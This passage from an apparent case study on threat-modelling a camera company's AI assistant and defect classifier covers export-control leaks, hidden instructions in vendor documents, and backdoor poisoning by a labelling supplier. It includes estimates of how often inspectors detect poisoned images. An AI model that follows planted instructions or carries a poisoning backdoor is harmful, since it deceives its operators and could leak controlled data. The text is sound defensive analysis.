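| Document store | A vendor's document contains hidden instructions | PHANTOM-B (prompt injection) | Have an employee approve vendors' documents before they become searchable |
| Document store | Someone marks a controlled document as uncontrolled | Export boundary | Treat every document as controlled until a specialist has classified it |
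| Answers to foreign persons | The filter lets a controlled passage through | Export boundary | Give foreign persons a separate index |
| Log | The monitoring company's staff read controlled passages | STRIDE (information disclosure) and export boundary | Send document numbers instead of text |

STRIDE alone would miss the wrong calibration temperature, because nobody has attacked the system and none of STRIDE's six categories covers false answers. PHANTOM-B alone would miss the employee who changes stored labels, because the classifier isn't a language model.

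Neither method reliably covers the dishonest labelling supplier, which the team found through the AI Exchange.

The release to foreign persons is less clear-cut. Besides the eight threats, Shostack's white paper includes a question about whether the team controls what data the model can access and where that information can be disclosed. A team that thought of nationality when it read "where" would find the problem. Most teams would probably think of servers and networks, so the red line is a more dependable prompt.

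The threat from vendors' documents is also easy to underestimate. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, guidance for researchers, warns that technical data from a vendor or collaborator may be controlled and tells researchers to check before they give foreign persons access. The camera company's count of 1,500 controlled documents includes only marked documents, so the true number may be higher.

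### What is the company going to do about it?

The team deals with the probable export violations first, without scoring them. On the day it finishes the table, it stops the log transfer, stops sending images to the supplier and suspends the 12 foreign persons' access to the assistant. It also asks a lawyer what to do about the passages already sent to the monitoring company. These steps are inconvenient but require no new software.

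The team then roughly sorts the other threats. A wrong answer from the assistant is probable and could ruin a batch of cameras, so the source passages are the next priority. Hidden instructions are plausible, but the assistant has no tools, so it can do little except give a bad answer. A backdoor in the downloaded model is possible, and the team accepts that risk on the written condition that the assistant never gets tools without a new review.

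Each response becomes a ticket in the company's ordinary task list, with one named owner. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked developers what would make them adopt a threat modelling method, the developers requested this, along with templates and short training sessions.

The team has to calculate whether inspecting a sample would expose a dishonest supplier, and whether a separate index is worth the effort when the assistant already has a filter, before it can choose either response.

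### Inspecting the supplier's images

Suppose 200 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier pass any faulty sensor with a certain mark. Those images make up 2% of the supplier's 10,000 but only 0.5% of the full dataset of 40,000, so inspectors should sample the supplier's batch.

A random sample of 300 images contains six poisoned ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. However, an inspector may not recognise a poisoned image. If inspectors recognise only one in ten, the chance that any given image in the sample is both poisoned and recognised is 0.2%. The chance of detecting at least one is then 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. Inspectors would have to check about 1,500 images to raise that chance to 95%.

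One in ten is slightly pessimistic. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, had 48 professional labellers look for poisoned images in sets of 1,000. The labellers caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, but less than 14% when it changed only the images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that 20 people who knew what backdoor triggers typically look like did no better than chance at picking the one poisoned image out of five.

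False alarms make the 45% less useful. The labellers in the 2022 study also flagged 9% of the clean images. At those rates, the company's inspectors would flag about 27 clean images in their sample of 300 and, on average, fewer than one poisoned image. Somebody would then have to work out which flags, if any, were correct.

The figure of 200 images is also an assumption. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which backdoors worked when 1% of the training data was poisoned and failed completely at 0.1%. The company's 0.5% lies between those rates. But Zeng and colleagues cite an attack on another image dataset that needed only 0.05%, which would be 20 of the company's images.

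| Poisoned images in the batch | Share that inspectors recognise | Chance that a sample of 300 exposes the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | All | 99.8% |
| 200 | 92% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 14% | 57% |
| 200 | 10% | 45% |
| 20 | 10% | 6% |

The company can avoid most of this uncertainty by changing the transfer program, which currently saves whatever files the supplier returns. The company took the photographs and still has the originals, so it can accept only the labels and attach them to its own copies. The supplier then can't alter the images. It can still send false labels, but people are much better at noticing those.

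At a recognition rate of 92%, a sample of 300 would be enough. The company shouldn't assume that rate, though, because the labellers in the study checked pictures of everyday things such as animals and vehicles. A faulty heat sensor labelled "sound" is harder to spot than a frog labelled "truck". The team can measure its inspectors' rate by hiding 50 known false labels among those it gives them. If the inspectors find 30, the team should use 60% in the calculation.

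If the inspectors confirm even one deliberately false label, the simplest response is to discard the whole batch and retrain on the other 30,000 images. If the classifier needs the extra data, the company could try a cleaning method such as the one in *SAGE* (2026), which uses a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned to search the rest.

The clean examples must not include any poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues found that one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones reduced one detector's success rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. The company should therefore take the clean examples from the images its own technicians labelled, and have a second technician check each one.

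### A filter or a separate index?

The assistant currently searches all 12,000 documents for everyone. When a foreign person asks a question, a filter is supposed to remove controlled passages before they reach the language model. The team estimates how often this will fail in a year:

- 12 people × 20 questions a day × 250 working days = 60,000 questions.
- If an eighth of the questions lead to a controlled document, the same share as in the store, that makes 7,500.
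- If the filter misses 1 in 500 of those, 15 controlled passages reach a foreign person.

A filter that works 99.8% of the time would therefore allow more than one release a month. The estimate assumes each question retrieves one passage. If the assistant retrieves five for each question, up to 75 controlled passages a year could get through.

Some of these might not legally count as releases. An answer that gave only the title of a controlled document probably wouldn't meet the definition in BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. The company can't assume that answers will be so limited, because engineers ask the assistant for technical details.

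It would be hard to prove that an improved filter was good enough. To expect fewer than one release a year, even with only one passage per question, the company would need a filter that misses fewer than 1 in 7,500 passages. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 22,500 tests without a miss.

With a separate index for foreign persons, the company would no longer rely on the filter. Foreign persons would search only the 10,500 uncontrolled documents, and the assistant can't retrieve a document that isn't in the index. Keeping controlled documents from them would then depend on whether the company has sorted the documents correctly.

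Suppose 1 in 500 of the controlled documents is wrongly marked as uncontrolled. The index for foreign persons would then contain three controlled documents. If the 60,000 questions are spread evenly across the documents, each document comes up nearly six times a year, so these three would lead to about 17 releases a year. On these figures, a separate index that relied on the existing labels would be no better than the filter.

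The separate index would still be the better choice because a filter that relies on the same labels would let those three documents through on top of its 15 random failures. A reviewer can also find the particular documents wrongly included in a separate index and remove them permanently, whereas the filter could fail on any controlled document at any time.

Finding three documents among 10,500 requires a full review, because a random sample of 300 has only an 8% chance of including any of the three. At two minutes per document, a full review would take 350 hours.

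The team therefore starts with an empty index. It asks the 12 foreign persons which documents they need, and an export specialist reviews those before anyone adds them. If they need 2,000 documents, the review takes about 67 hours. The specialist checks documents about the 9-frame camera most carefully, because these are the most likely to look harmless but still explain how to make the sensor. Service files also need care, because the control list separately covers software that removes the camera's frame-rate limit.

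Foreign persons will sometimes get no answer to a question that an uncontrolled document could have answered. They can ask for the document, and the specialist can add it. The 48 US persons still have access to the full index, so the company also has to remind them not to paste answers into messages to foreign colleagues.

### Did the company do a good job?

The team first checks the table against its methods. Shostack suggests asking whether there is at least one of each PHANTOM-B threat, and the table has nothing under anthropomorphization. The team looks again and finds that the developers had backed up the filter with an instruction telling the assistant never to discuss controlled cameras with foreign persons. They had expected the model to obey as a careful employee would. The separate index makes the instruction unnecessary, and the team removes it so that nobody relies on it later.

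For the assistant, the team also wants a list of threats from an outside source. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a catalogue of threats and remedies from 43 publications. A user describes how a retrieval system is set up, and the catalogue returns the risks that apply to it. The team checks these risks against its own rows and records why it leaves any out.

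Next, an engineer who hasn't seen the table analyses the diagram alone and lists eight threats. Six of them match the team's ten, which suggests a total of 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13. The two lists together contain 12, so the team has probably missed at least one more. The engineer's two new threats are both worth having:

- *A saboteur marks a faulty sensor so that the classifier passes it.* No poisoning is necessary, because the saboteur can experiment until a mark works. The company accepts this threat, since every finished camera also has to produce a clear test image before it ships.
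- *A foreign person maintains the training code.* Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, this could be a deemed export, because the classifier's code may be controlled under 6D991. The diagram showed the code but not the people who write it. The company moves the work to a US person until it has a formal classification.

The second of these is a serious omission because the team had drawn an export boundary but overlooked someone who crosses it every day. The team adds "Who can read or change each process?" to its template.

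Finally, the team tests its defences on a copy of the system. A script logs in as an invented foreign person and searches for each of the 1,500 controlled documents by number and by title, and should find none. This test can't reveal a controlled document that nobody has marked, so the specialist also reads 100 of the assistant's answers to foreign persons each month. To test the new transfer program, an engineer alters some images in a returned batch and confirms that the dataset still contains the originals.

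### What would make the team start again?

The team writes down the assumptions behind its decisions and who will notice if one of them stops being true:

| Change | Why it matters | What the team redoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The labelling supplier starts to provide its own images | The company no longer has originals to compare | The whole inspection calculation, with the lower recognition rates |
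| The assistant gets a tool, such as email | A backdoor or hidden instruction could send data out | Both threats, including the one the team accepted |
| A software update lets the cheaper camera take more than 9 frames a second | The exemption no longer applies | The classification of the camera and all its documents |
| The company hires a foreign person, or an employee's residency status changes | The export boundary moves | Access to the index, the source code and the images |
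| A customer orders a military version | The arms rules may apply, and they count past citizenships | The export boundary for everyone who works on it |

Someone outside the engineering team has to report most of these changes. Before the engineers do, the personnel department knows about a new employee and the sales department knows about the military order. The company therefore adds a question about the assistant and the classifier to the forms that both departments already fill in.

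The team also reopens the threat model immediately after one confirmed poisoned image or one unlawful release. It doesn't wait for a pattern because it assumes in its figures that inspectors miss most poisoned images, and a release may never be discovered if nobody looks for it.
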